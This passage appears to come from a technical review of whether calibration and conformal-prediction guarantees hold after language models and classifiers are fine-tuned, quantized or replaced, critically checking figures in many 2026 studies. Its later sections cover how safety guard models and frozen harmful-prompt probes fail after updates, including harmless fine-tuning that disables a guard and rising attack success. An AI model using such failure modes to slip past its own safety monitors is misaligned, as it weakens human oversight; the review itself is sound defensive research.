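Coverage on MNLI fell by 53 points, but Pythia-1.4B's accuracy was only 30% before the fall. MNLI has three possible answers, so guessing would get about 33%. The model had evidently not learned the task, and its accuracy had almost no room to fall. If the labels are equally common and the prediction sets are unrelated to the right answer, coverage is the average number of labels per set divided by three. Coverage of 90% then requires an average of 2.7 labels per set, and a 53-point fall means that the average shrank to 1.1. The model may only have become more confident in its guesses. The stale threshold did fail, but this case can't show that coverage declines while a model can still do the task.

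The accuracy figures also contradict each other. The researchers' own remedy, calibration replay, computes a new threshold after each update without changing the weights, so its accuracy loss should equal that of plain fine-tuning. For Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence, the loss is 8 points in one table, close to the 8.3 for plain fine-tuning. But it is only 1.9 points in the comparison with the ten other methods, which would mean that calibration replay preserves accuracy better than nine of them.

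It is also unclear how Shihab and colleagues measured the coverage losses that remain after recalibration, which they report as 0.9 to 2.3 points in all 40 combinations of model and sequence. With 200 new calibration examples per task, coverage should average slightly above the 90% target, so losses relative to that target should average about zero. The figures make sense if a "loss" is the distance from 90% in either direction, which would average about 1.7 points. But then a rise to 100% would count as a 10-point loss and inflate the headline average of 20.6 points. The figures would also make sense if the researchers measured losses from a starting coverage above 90%, such as the 92% of Llama-3 8B.

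Some of the paper's stated quantities are impossible or inconsistent. The paper reports 13,000 examples per task for training, calibration and testing, but COPA, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, has only 1,000 questions in total. The paper also says that experience replay at 1% of the training data stores "roughly 100,000" examples, compared with 1,600 for calibration replay, but 1% of eight tasks with 10,000 training examples each is 800.

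The paper also treats other research carelessly. It credits two surveys, one on conformal prediction for language and one on continual learning, to different authors than *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) lists for the same titles. It also calls prediction sets for changing models a "blind spot" of both fields. But *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (2024) had already found that methods for training on a sequence of tasks don't by themselves produce calibrated models, and *Model Uncertainty Quantification by Conformal Prediction in Continual Learning* (Gao and Liu, 2025) had applied conformal prediction to models trained this way.

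As of October 2026, the study appears to have no independent replication or published critique. Shihab and colleagues plan to release their code, data splits and results for each task once a journal or conference accepts the paper. Until then, the direction of their main result is more credible than its size. Theory predicts that coverage can fall without much change in accuracy, and the effect appears in all five models. The average coverage loss of 20.6 points, and its ratio to accuracy loss, could change considerably if the calculation excluded tasks the models had never learned.

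### The same weights with different settings

A much smaller change than fine-tuning can also invalidate a threshold. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only two settings after calibration, both of which operators often adjust when running a model. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature divides the model's raw outputs, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles them, as in the earlier example of the filter with doubled logits.

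The experiment covered eight small language models and 12 combinations of settings, made up of three levels of quantization and four temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. The researchers ran each model with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5 and tried thresholds from all 12 combinations. The target coverage was 90%, and the table gives the average coverage across the eight models.

| Data set | Threshold from the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 |
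|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topics of encyclopedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth data set, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target.

Nine of the 11 other settings have a temperature above 0.5, so most of these thresholds came from a less confident version of the model. When an answer is a single token, the unit of text a language model works with, lowering the temperature can't change which answer is most probable. It only takes probability away from the others. The low coverage is therefore good evidence for the mechanism that Shihab and colleagues propose, because forgetting can't explain it. The pattern also fits the limit that accuracy sets on this kind of loss, since coverage drops most on the hard exam questions,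 which small models often get wrong.

When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the 4-bit weights and averaged over all four temperatures, the results depended much more on the model. On DBpedia-14, coverage with the worst threshold ranged from 22% for one model to 89% for another. Other combinations of settings gave coverage above the target. The very low figures could be due to empty prediction sets after the models lost confidence, but the researchers did not test this. They also say they have no theory to predict which changes will do harm. They conclude that changing either temperature or quantization alone is enough to reduce coverage, but their averages can't fully separate the two effects because the thresholds come from settings that may differ in both.

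### One threshold for many models

Some model changes barely affect a threshold's coverage. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, trained 480 small models on synthetic data to reproduce the averaged predictions of four other models, varying the amount of data and the numerical precision. When they applied one model's threshold to the rest, mean coverage stayed within 3 percentage points of the 90% target.

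All 480 models were approximating the same distribution, so good training made their scores more alike. Sequential fine-tuning instead pulls a model towards a different task with each update. Dubey and Huo also prove a bound that makes this condition explicit. If a threshold from model A remains in use for model B, then

lost coverage ≤ ε(A) + ε(B), where ε = f × (K + √(2K))

Here K is the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, a standard measure of prediction error, and f limits how tightly the scores of a perfect model can cluster around any value. If f is 1 and K is 0.005 for both models, each ε is 0.105, and the bound allows a loss of 21 points. The bound is small only if both models predict the calibrated task almost perfectly. An update that makes the model forget that task raises K for model B, and the bound soon becomes too large to be useful.

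### A new threshold and a new mix of questions

Zhou and Cheng studied what happens when developers recalibrate after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three language models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on one subject area after another, using 10,000 examples for each area, and then set the thresholds on the final model. The models answered open-ended questions, and each prediction set contained the answers that a model gave often enough when asked the same question repeatedly.

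With Llama-3.1-8B and quiz questions from five subjects, coverage was on target when the test questions were spread fairly evenly across subjects, too high when geography questions dominated, and too low when entertainment questions dominated. The model had been fine-tuned on geography last and did better on it. Fine-tuning can therefore make a threshold more sensitive to the mix of questions by leaving the model better at some subjects than at others, although Zhou and Cheng did not compare this sensitivity before and after training.

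Zhou and Cheng's experiment did not include stale thresholds, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 20.6-point loss. To avoid stale thresholds, they had to generate new answers to the calibration questions after each round of fine-tuning, because answers from an earlier version of the model are not exchangeable with those from the current one.

### Certifying a fine-tuning run in advance

These experiments all measure damage after the model has changed. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, instead tried to certify before a LoRA run that the model would keep particular facts. Their certificate bounds the probability, over random orderings of the training examples, that the run makes the model lose a given fact. It does not bound coverage or false-positive rates, but it addresses the same problem of keeping a guarantee valid through an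 update.

For each of 64 facts, they track the margin, which is the logarithm of the right answer's probability minus that of the strongest of three alternatives. The model has forgotten the fact if the margin falls below zero. The method has three steps:

1. Run the fine-tuning once and record how close each margin comes to a boundary just above zero. Call this distance a.
2. Repeat parts of the run with small changes to the weights, and measure how each margin responds.
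3. Use the responses to estimate how much a different order of examples could move the margin.

The bound on the probability of forgetting is

exp( −(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)) )

where V is the estimated variance of the margin, c is the most that a single training step can move it, and R measures how much the responses change during the run. The formula comes from Freedman's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but allows each step to depend on the previous ones. If a is 1 and V and c are both 0.05, the bound is 0.6% for R = 0.2 and 44% for R = 0.7. If R is as large as a, there is no bound at all.

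Su and Zhang certified a fact when its bound was below 5%, and then usually ran the fine-tuning 32 more times to see whether the model forgot it. A simplified version of the bound, with R set to zero, certified 3,748 facts across 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. It failed on 34 facts, in 14 of the combinations. For each of these facts, R was at least as large as a. The complete bound never certifies a fact when that is the case, and it held in all 112 combinations.

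The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the results, so they preregistered two more studies, which supplied 43 of the 112 combinations. The complete bound held in all 43. The simplified bound failed on only three facts in these studies, so most of the evidence about where it fails comes from the earlier data.

The test is lenient for facts whose bounds are close to the 5% limit. It corrects for checking 64 facts at once, and at the usual significance level a fact with a bound of 5% counts as a failure only if it is forgotten in at least 8 of the 32 runs, or 25%. A fact with a much smaller bound counts as a failure if it is forgotten in one or two runs.

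The proof applies to a linear approximation of the model. That approximation predicted the effect of small weight changes very well, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In one Qwen model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest one the researchers had used to check the approximation.

Su and Zhang's runs were also short, with 40 or 80 steps of plain gradient descent. Shihab and colleagues trained for about 940 steps per task with AdamW, a variant of the widely used Adam optimizer. Su and Zhang found that under Adam, the responses stopped being proportional to the changes in the weights after about ten steps, so their certificate doesn't yet cover the usual kind of fine-tuning.

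## Single fine-tuning experiments on image, language and safety classifiers

Most studies of fine-tuning and calibration involve no certificate. Researchers fine-tune a model once, measure its calibration error, and sometimes compare the result with the model before fine-tuning. These measurements still test the stationarity assumption. If the ECE on the same kind of inputs clearly rises, the joint distribution of scores and labels has changed, and a certificate computed from the old scores is no longer justified. A steady ECE doesn't prove that the distribution is unchanged, because the error rates at a threshold can change while the calibration stays good.

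### Image classifiers built on pre-trained models

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues showed that a classifier can be much better calibrated if training starts from a pre-trained model instead of random weights. In *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*, Mohta and Raffel (2021) found that this benefit shrinks when the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks come from different domains.

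In a much larger study, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks. Some started from random weights, and others from the image encoders of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for later adaptation. For each task, the researchers tested the models on images like the training images and on images with a realistic shift, such as mammograms from a different scanner or tissue slides with a different stain. The classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated on the shifted images than those trained from scratch, whichever calibration method the researchers applied. A check on model size indicated that this advantage came from the pre-training rather than the size of the foundation models.

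Roschewitz and colleagues also compared five training methods and ten ways of correcting the probabilities after training. The corrections that worked best on shifted images were all fitted on the usual calibration set plus unrelated photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the calibration images. Simple temperature scaling with these extra photographs did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. Without any correction, the best-calibrated models on shifted images were usually those trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which penalise very confident predictions.

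Better calibration on shifted images often came with worse calibration on the original ones. For example, suppose a two-class model is 90% confident in every prediction, and is right 90% of the time on the original images and 75% of the time on the shifted ones. A temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to 75%, because the odds fall from 9 to 3. This removes the calibration error on the shifted images but creates an error of 15 points on the originals. No single temperature suits both sets of images, so an operator has to know which kind the classifier will receive. The extra pictures also stopped helping when the researchers averaged the predictions of three models. For these ensembles, ordinary temperature scaling of each model before averaging worked best.

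A developer who holds an old certificate needs to know how the fine-tuned model compares with the same model before fine-tuning, rather than with one trained from scratch. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that can sort images into named classes without further training. CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on five collections of shifted images, including sketches. Models fine-tuned with three earlier methods, all meant to keep CLIP robust, were more accurate on the shifted images than the original CLIP but had a higher ECE there. This is compatible with the results of Roschewitz and colleagues, since a fine-tuned model can be better calibrated than one trained from scratch and still worse calibrated than it was before fine-tuning.

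Oh and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the calibration error on shifted data. The bound adds the error on the original data, a term d/σ, and allowances for sampling and for how well any one model can fit both populations. The number of features is d, and σ is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. The proof scales every feature to a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues average 1 and σ is at most 1. The d/σ term is therefore at least d, but the calibration error is a mean squared difference between probabilities and can't exceed 1, so the theorem can't serve as a certificate. It did motivate a training method called CaRot, which encourages more varied image features and trains the model to match a slowly updated average of itself. Oh and colleagues report that CaRot improved both accuracy and ECE on original and shifted images.

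### Classes missing from the fine-tuning data

Developers often fine-tune a classifier on only some of its classes, and its accuracy on the other classes then drops sharply. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found that this happened because fine-tuning had raised the logits of the fine-tuned classes above those of the others. Logits are the raw outputs, one per class, that a multi-class model turns into probabilities. The model could still tell the other classes apart, and its internal features often separated them better than before.

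In a hypothetical example, a photograph shows a kettle, a class absent from the fine-tuning data, and the only other plausible label is "mug", a class that was present.

| | Logit for kettle | Logit for mug | Probability of kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5 | 4 | 73% |
| After fine-tuning | 5.5 | 7 | 18% |
| After adding 3 to the absent classes | 8.5 | 7 | 82% |

To fix this, the developers have to add a constant to the logits of the absent classes only. Temperature scaling can't do it, because dividing all logits by the same number leaves the mug ahead. One method in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* estimates the constant from the fine-tuning images alone. For each image, it takes the average logit of the wrong classes that were in the fine-tuning data and subtracts the average logit of the absent classes. The two averages are similar before fine-tuning, so the gap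 afterward measures the bias that fine-tuning introduced.

Mai and colleagues call this correction "calibration", but they use it to recover accuracy. Correcting the bias does not guarantee that predictions made with 82% probability are right 82% of the time. Their finding still matters for a certificate because fine-tuning can reduce the coverage of prediction sets. If these sets include every class with a probability of at least 20%, the kettle's set no longer contains the correct class after fine-tuning. Testing only the fine-tuned classes would not reveal this loss.

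Fine-tuning doesn't always worsen calibration on classes missing from the fine-tuning data. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) reports accuracy and ECE after every epoch. Early in training, ECE fell, especially on the missing classes. With further training, the model's confidence changed more than its accuracy improved. Some fine-tuned models became overconfident and others underconfident, although the overconfidence was more severe in the examples shown. The distance between the logits of the fine-tuned and original CLIP gave information about calibration that accuracy did not.

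Unrelated images can also improve calibration when used during fine-tuning. In an experiment on four data sets, *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) regularised the training of CLIP's image side with ImageNet photographs from classes unlike those in the task. This lowered the calibration error on new classes.

### Language models after fine-tuning

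During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its expected loss is lowest when it gives each continuation its true probability. Preference training, which rewards the answers people prefer, doesn't have this property. If answer A is right 70% of the time and the model gets a point for each right answer, its expected score is highest when it always chooses A, which means giving A a probability of 1.

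OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) compares the model's calibration before and after post-training on a subset of the MMLU exam questions. The ECE was 0.007 after pre-training and 0.074 after post-training, which included preference training. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the different training steps. Nakkiran and colleagues later found a similar pattern in other models. Pre-trained models were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, and instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration.

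Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the pre-training objective, can also do damage. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught the language model Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. They then asked it questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had it rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They scored these ratings with the Brier score, here their mean squared error. The table gives changes in percentage points for some of the methods they compared.

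| Method | How it limits forgetting | Accuracy on new facts | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | 53.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | Nothing | 83.5% | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 82.3% | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| L2 regularisation | Penalises distance from the old weights | 83.5% | −12.0 | +13.6 |
| FINCH | Takes smaller steps when the loss is high | 83.3% | −2.6 | +9.1 |
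| STM | Ignores words that the model finds very surprising | 53.8% | −0.7 | +1.9 |

A higher Brier score is worse. STM did little damage, but the model also learned almost nothing with it. With FINCH, the researchers' own method, the model learned the new facts as well as with standard fine-tuning, and its Brier score rose less.

The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so part of its rise comes from lost accuracy. If an answer changes from right to wrong while the model's stated confidence stays at 90%, its squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.81. A 13.9-point drop in accuracy would therefore raise the Brier score by about 11 points at a constant confidence of 90%, and by 13.9 points at 100%. Nearly all of the 14.7-point rise under standard fine-tuning could have come from more wrong answers at unchanged confidence. Lost accuracy explains at most 2.6 of FINCH's 9.1 points,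 so most of that rise probably came from changes in the stated confidence. FINCH seems to have preserved accuracy better than calibration. These estimates are rough, because the model may have answered differently when it was also prompted for its confidence, and because some answers may have changed from wrong to right.

These results come from one small model and concern confidence expressed in words, which can behave differently from the probabilities a certificate would use.

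FINCH is based on a theorem that limits how much one training step can increase the loss on old examples:

increase ≤ C₁ × r × √L + C₂ × r² × L

Here r is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and L is the current loss on the new data. FINCH makes r proportional to 1/√L, so it takes half as large a step when the loss is 4 as when it is 1. The proof bounds how much ln p, the logarithm of the right answer's probability, can change for any old example. Shihab and colleagues' bound on lost coverage requires this same quantity, because their nonconformity score is −ln p. In principle, a developer could therefore add up the limits for all steps to bound lost coverage. But C₁ and C₂ have to hold for every possible input to the network, and Prashant and colleagues prove only that such constants exist. They also prove the theorem for plain gradient descent but train with AdamW.

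### Guard models before any adaptation

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or harmful. It usually outputs its label as a word, and an analyst can get a probability by rescaling the model's next-word probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" to add up to 1. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Average ECEs ranged from 14% to 29% on prompts and from 11% to 28% on answers. The models tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their labels a confidence above 90%.

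*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for newer guards on seven data sets. Six mix safe and harmful texts, and the seventh, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The ranking column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, uses no threshold.

| Guard | Ranking, six mixed sets | ECE, six mixed sets | ECE, PHTest | ECE, all seven |
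|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 7.7% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 8.8% | 23.8% | 10.9% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 90.6% | 8.9% | 29.5% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 12.2% | 23.5% | 13.8% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 71.8% | 16.7% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 81.4% | 19.2% | 65.4% | 25.8% |

Qwen3Guard 8B is the best guard at ranking but has only a middling ECE. The calibration order also depends on the data. WildGuard is better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 on the mixed sets, but it is so much worse on PHTest that it is worse overall.

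Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, is the best calibrated. It compares how well the text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe" instead of predicting a verdict, and they attribute its low ECE to this approach. When they ran the same weights as an ordinary verdict-predicting guard, accuracy and ranking got worse, but they report no ECE for that version, so the training data could also explain why LLaDA-Guard is better calibrated than the other models.

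The two studies report different calibration errors for the guards they both tested. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 14.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 19.8% for WildGuard, while the newer study, by Lek and colleagues, reports 7.7% and 8.0%. The newer figures are also lower for both guards on the three other data sets that both studies used unfiltered. Both studies measure confidence calibration, so the difference must come from details such as the prompt template, the bins or the method of extracting probabilities. This difference is as large as many reported effects of fine-tuning, so comparing a guard before and after an update is informative only if the same team measures both versions in the same way.

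A guard's calibration can also change when developers replace the chatbot it checks. A guard takes only text as input, unlike a probe, which uses the chatbot's internal states. Replacing the chatbot therefore doesn't change the guard's score for a given text, but it does change which texts the guard receives. Liu and colleagues found that the first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. Some of the sets of answers may be small, since two guards made no errors on one model's answers, and ECE is unreliable on small samples.

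The prompt can change how a guard classifies the same answer. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with a harmful one, and asked the guards to judge only the answer. With the harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard flagged 42 percentage points more of the answers, and WildGuard 31 points more. An alarm threshold certified on answers to harmless prompts could therefore produce far too many false alarms during an attack, even if the guard hasn't changed.

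### Guard models fine-tuned on harmless data

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, report that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can stop a guard from working. They trained three guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, using rank-8 LoRA for about 190 steps. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to label each output as a refusal, as compliance, or as ambiguous if it matched neither.

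| Guard | Refusals before | Refusals after | Ambiguous before | Ambiguous after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |

Chance can't explain the result for Granite Guardian. With 20 prompts, 17 refusals are compatible with a true refusal rate between 62% and 97%, while zero refusals are compatible with a rate of at most 14%. Llama Guard 3 went from one refusal to three, a change in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning degraded all three guards.

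The bigger problem is that they measured whether the guard refused prompts, when its task is to label them. By the keyword test, the unmodified Llama Guard 3 refused one harmful prompt in 20. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the same model had an F1 score of 88% on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a guard flags with the share of its flags that are right. The keyword test evidently misses most of this guard's ability to classify prompts.

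A test with only harmful prompts also rewards guards that flag everything. Granite Guardian 2B had by far the most refusals before fine-tuning, but in Lek and colleagues' study the 2B version flagged 72% of the harmless prompts in PHTest. (Their tables call it version 3.0, the one that Hossain and colleagues used, while their appendix calls it 3.1.)

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, which teaches a model to answer instructions, may stop a guard from writing verdicts without removing the information needed for them. Hossain and colleagues argue from Granite Guardian's internal states that it lost this information as well. Before fine-tuning, its average states for harmful and harmless prompts were 12.19 apart. Afterwards the distance was 0.00, and so was the similarity between the new states and the old ones. The same training only reduced the distance in Llama Guard 3 from 12.34 to 9.97. Granite Guardian's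 measures would all be exactly zero if its final states were all zero, for example because software had replaced invalid numbers with zeros after an overflow. A numerical failure in this one run is at least as plausible as a general weakness of specialised guards, and it would also explain why every output was ambiguous.

In a second test of WildGuard, with more prompts, the share of successful attacks across four benchmarks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, as judged by Llama Guard 3. This is better evidence that the fine-tuning changed WildGuard's behaviour, but it still doesn't show how many harmful prompts WildGuard would label as safe.

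The study contains no measure of calibration and no false-positive rate, but Liu and colleagues' method could supply both. An analyst would record the guard's probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" on a few thousand labelled safe and unsafe prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and compare the ECE, the AUROC and the error rates at the old threshold. A new threshold would be enough if the AUROC stayed about the same, but the guard would need retraining if it fell to 0.5. Fine-tuning the guards on labelled prompts from a new field would also help, since a hospital that adapts a guard is more likely to use medical prompts with verdicts than general instructions with answers.

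### Which kinds of fine-tuning go with worse calibration

Fine-tuning tends to damage calibration on inputs that its data left out, such as absent classes, shifted images and general questions. The usual training loss rewards accurate probabilities only on the fine-tuning examples. Calibration measured on the new task is therefore weak evidence about whether a certificate for the old task still holds.

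The number of trained weights seems to matter much less. LoRA raised Qwen's Brier score as much as full fine-tuning did, and penalizing distance from the old weights reduced the rise by only about one point. Changes in the outputs are more informative, both for CLIP and in Shihab and colleagues' sequential experiments.

The studies disagree about whether fine-tuning harms calibration, and the length of training may be part of the reason. In the CLIP experiment, the ECE improved before problems appeared. Prashant and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on the new facts, which may not be the best calibrated version on anything else. Overconfidence is more common, but some fine-tuned CLIP models were underconfident, and lowering every probability by a standard amount would have made their calibration worse.

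## Frozen classifiers on changed language models: simulated drift and released updates

Several studies from 2026 kept a probe fixed and changed the internal states it reads from its backbone. They added noise to the states, fine-tuned or compressed the backbone, or replaced it with a later release. None of these probes had a certificate. The studies measured how well the probes still ranked texts, their error rates at an old threshold and, in the simulation, how far off their probabilities were.

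### Noise in a toxicity classifier's inputs

Sahoo and colleagues took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, from the public Civil Comments dataset. A Qwen language model turned each comment into an embedding, the model's internal state at the last token scaled to length 1. They trained a logistic regression on 7,000 of the embeddings to recognise toxic comments and kept 2,000 for testing. The classifier's AUROC on the clean test embeddings was between 0.85 and 0.90. They then added noise to the test embeddings, scaled them back to length 1, and ran the same classifier on them.

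A parameter σ sets the amount of noise. When σ was below 0.01, AUROC fell by less than 5%. At σ = 0.02, AUROC was close to 0.50, no better than guessing, and stayed there as the noise increased.

Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but the classifier's mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its wrong predictions had a confidence above 0.8. Monitoring mean confidence would therefore have given an operator little warning that the classifier no longer worked.

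The paper gives two different sets of calibration figures. In the text, the ECE rises from 1.2% without noise to 22.6% at the highest noise level, while in the caption of the reliability diagrams it rises from 6.1% to 26.9%. Calibration gets severely worse in both, but the starting values differ by a factor of five. The figures for confident errors also disagree slightly. The paper reports that 38.4% of all test comments received a wrong prediction with high confidence. Since 48.3% of predictions were wrong, that would be 80% of the errors, not the 72% the paper gives.

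Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. But their base model has 0.6 billion weights and their instruction-tuned model has 4 billion, so the difference in size could also explain this.

### How far the noise turns an embedding

The paper describes noise of 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree, which would make the collapse alarming, since almost any update might change the states that much. For the paper's Gaussian noise, the figure is wrong. This noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each of the embedding's 896 coordinates. The length of the added vector is therefore about

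0.02 × √896 = 0.60

compared with 1 for the embedding itself. In so many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given embedding, so the embedding turns by arctan(0.60), or about 31 degrees.

Sahoo and colleagues also tested directional noise, which adds the same vector of length σ to every embedding, and rotation, which mixes each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself. The formulas in their appendix give very different angles for the three types of drift.

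| Kind of noise | Turn at σ = 0.02 | Turn at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 31° | 77° |
| Directional | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| Rotation | 1.8° | 13.5° |

With Gaussian noise, the collapse between 0.01 and 0.02 thus happens as the turn grows from about 17 to 31 degrees.

Real updates can rotate a model's states this far without ruining a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. These were the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 reasoning model. Distillation rotated the states of individual prompts by roughly 16 to 38 degrees (cosines of 0.96 to 0.79). On XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming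 words, the probes' AUROC on the distilled models changed by only −0.011 to +0.010.

Tsatsos also looked at models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning alone. These models' states had turned by at most about 1.1 degrees, which was too little to test whether a probe still works, so Tsatsos excluded the models from the study.

Whether the states of different texts move together matters more than the angle. A shift common to all texts does not change how a linear probe ranks them, but Gaussian noise changes each output by a different random amount. The noise is also equally strong in every direction, so it can be much larger than the signal for a probe that relies on directions in which the embeddings barely vary.

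Tsatsos found evidence that real changes are less harmful than expected from their angle. The line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees across the eight successors. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes, compared with the 82% to 86% expected if the loss depended on this rotation alone.

The same reasoning casts doubt on part of the simulation. Directional noise adds one fixed vector to every embedding, so it should move all the outputs by nearly the same amount and leave AUROC almost unchanged. Scaling the embeddings back to length 1 changes this only slightly. But Sahoo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.52 for all three kinds of noise at the highest level, and interpret this as fundamental fragility. The formula for directional noise can't produce that result, so either the code did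 something different from the formula or a fault elsewhere in the experiment affected all the noisy tests.

The paper's theoretical explanation doesn't predict a collapse either. It assumes that the classifier's raw output is about 1 and that noise of 0.02 adds a random error with variance 896 × 0.02², or 0.36. An error of that size would flip the output's sign only about 5% of the time. However, the calculation omits the step where the classifier divides each coordinate by its spread. This step magnifies the noise, so the real effect could be much larger.

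Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may cause a different kind of drift. Their experiment is best read as showing that a classifier can lose its ability to rank examples correctly while its confidence stays high.

### False-positive rates after public releases

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens to the false-positive rate at a fixed alarm threshold when the backbone is updated, using public models with up to 9 billion weights. They trained probes on an old model to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the probes on a newer model without changing the probes' weights or thresholds.

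The probes are logistic regressions that read the states of one layer, averaged over the prompt's tokens. For each comparison, Shire and Kim trained five versions of the probe. They also randomly split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into a calibration part, which set the threshold, and a test part.

They call a probe "calibrated" when its operating point is where the operator set it, not when its probabilities match observed frequencies, and they report no ECE. Their threshold is the lowest one with an observed false-positive rate of at most 1%. The true false-positive rate of such a threshold can exceed the limit even without a model update, as in the simulations by Tong and colleagues, so it is weaker than a certified threshold.

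The main results come from two phases and cover 18 combinations of update and data set. In the first phase, every update started from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The prompts come from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, two public collections of safety data.

| Update, first phase | Prompts | New false-positive rate ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
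| Mistral-7B v0.1 to Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | −0.006 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to Instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | −0.004 |
| Gemma-2-9B to Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B to Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.4 | 42% → 54% | +0.005 |
| Llama-3-8B to Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 70% → 80% | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.2 | 41% → 54% | +0.004 |
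| Qwen2.5-7B to Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | +0.004 |
| OLMo-2-7B to Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 3.1 | 38% → 57% | +0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.000 |

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table lists this increase as a factor of 17.4 because it averages 1,000 ratios instead of dividing one average rate by the other.) An operator who receives 10,000 harmless prompts a day would see daily false alarms rise from about 100 to about 1,500. The probe also caught nearly twice as many harmful prompts, but this trade-off was unintended.

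AUROC shows almost none of this. It fell by 0.0058 in the worst case, the largest change in either phase. The ROC curve hardly moved, but the old threshold now corresponds to a different point on it.

The second phase used only WildGuardMix. All but one of the old models had already been instruction-tuned; the exception was a base model. Developers usually do instruction tuning in stages, first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then with preference training. The last five rows of the table follow individual stages.

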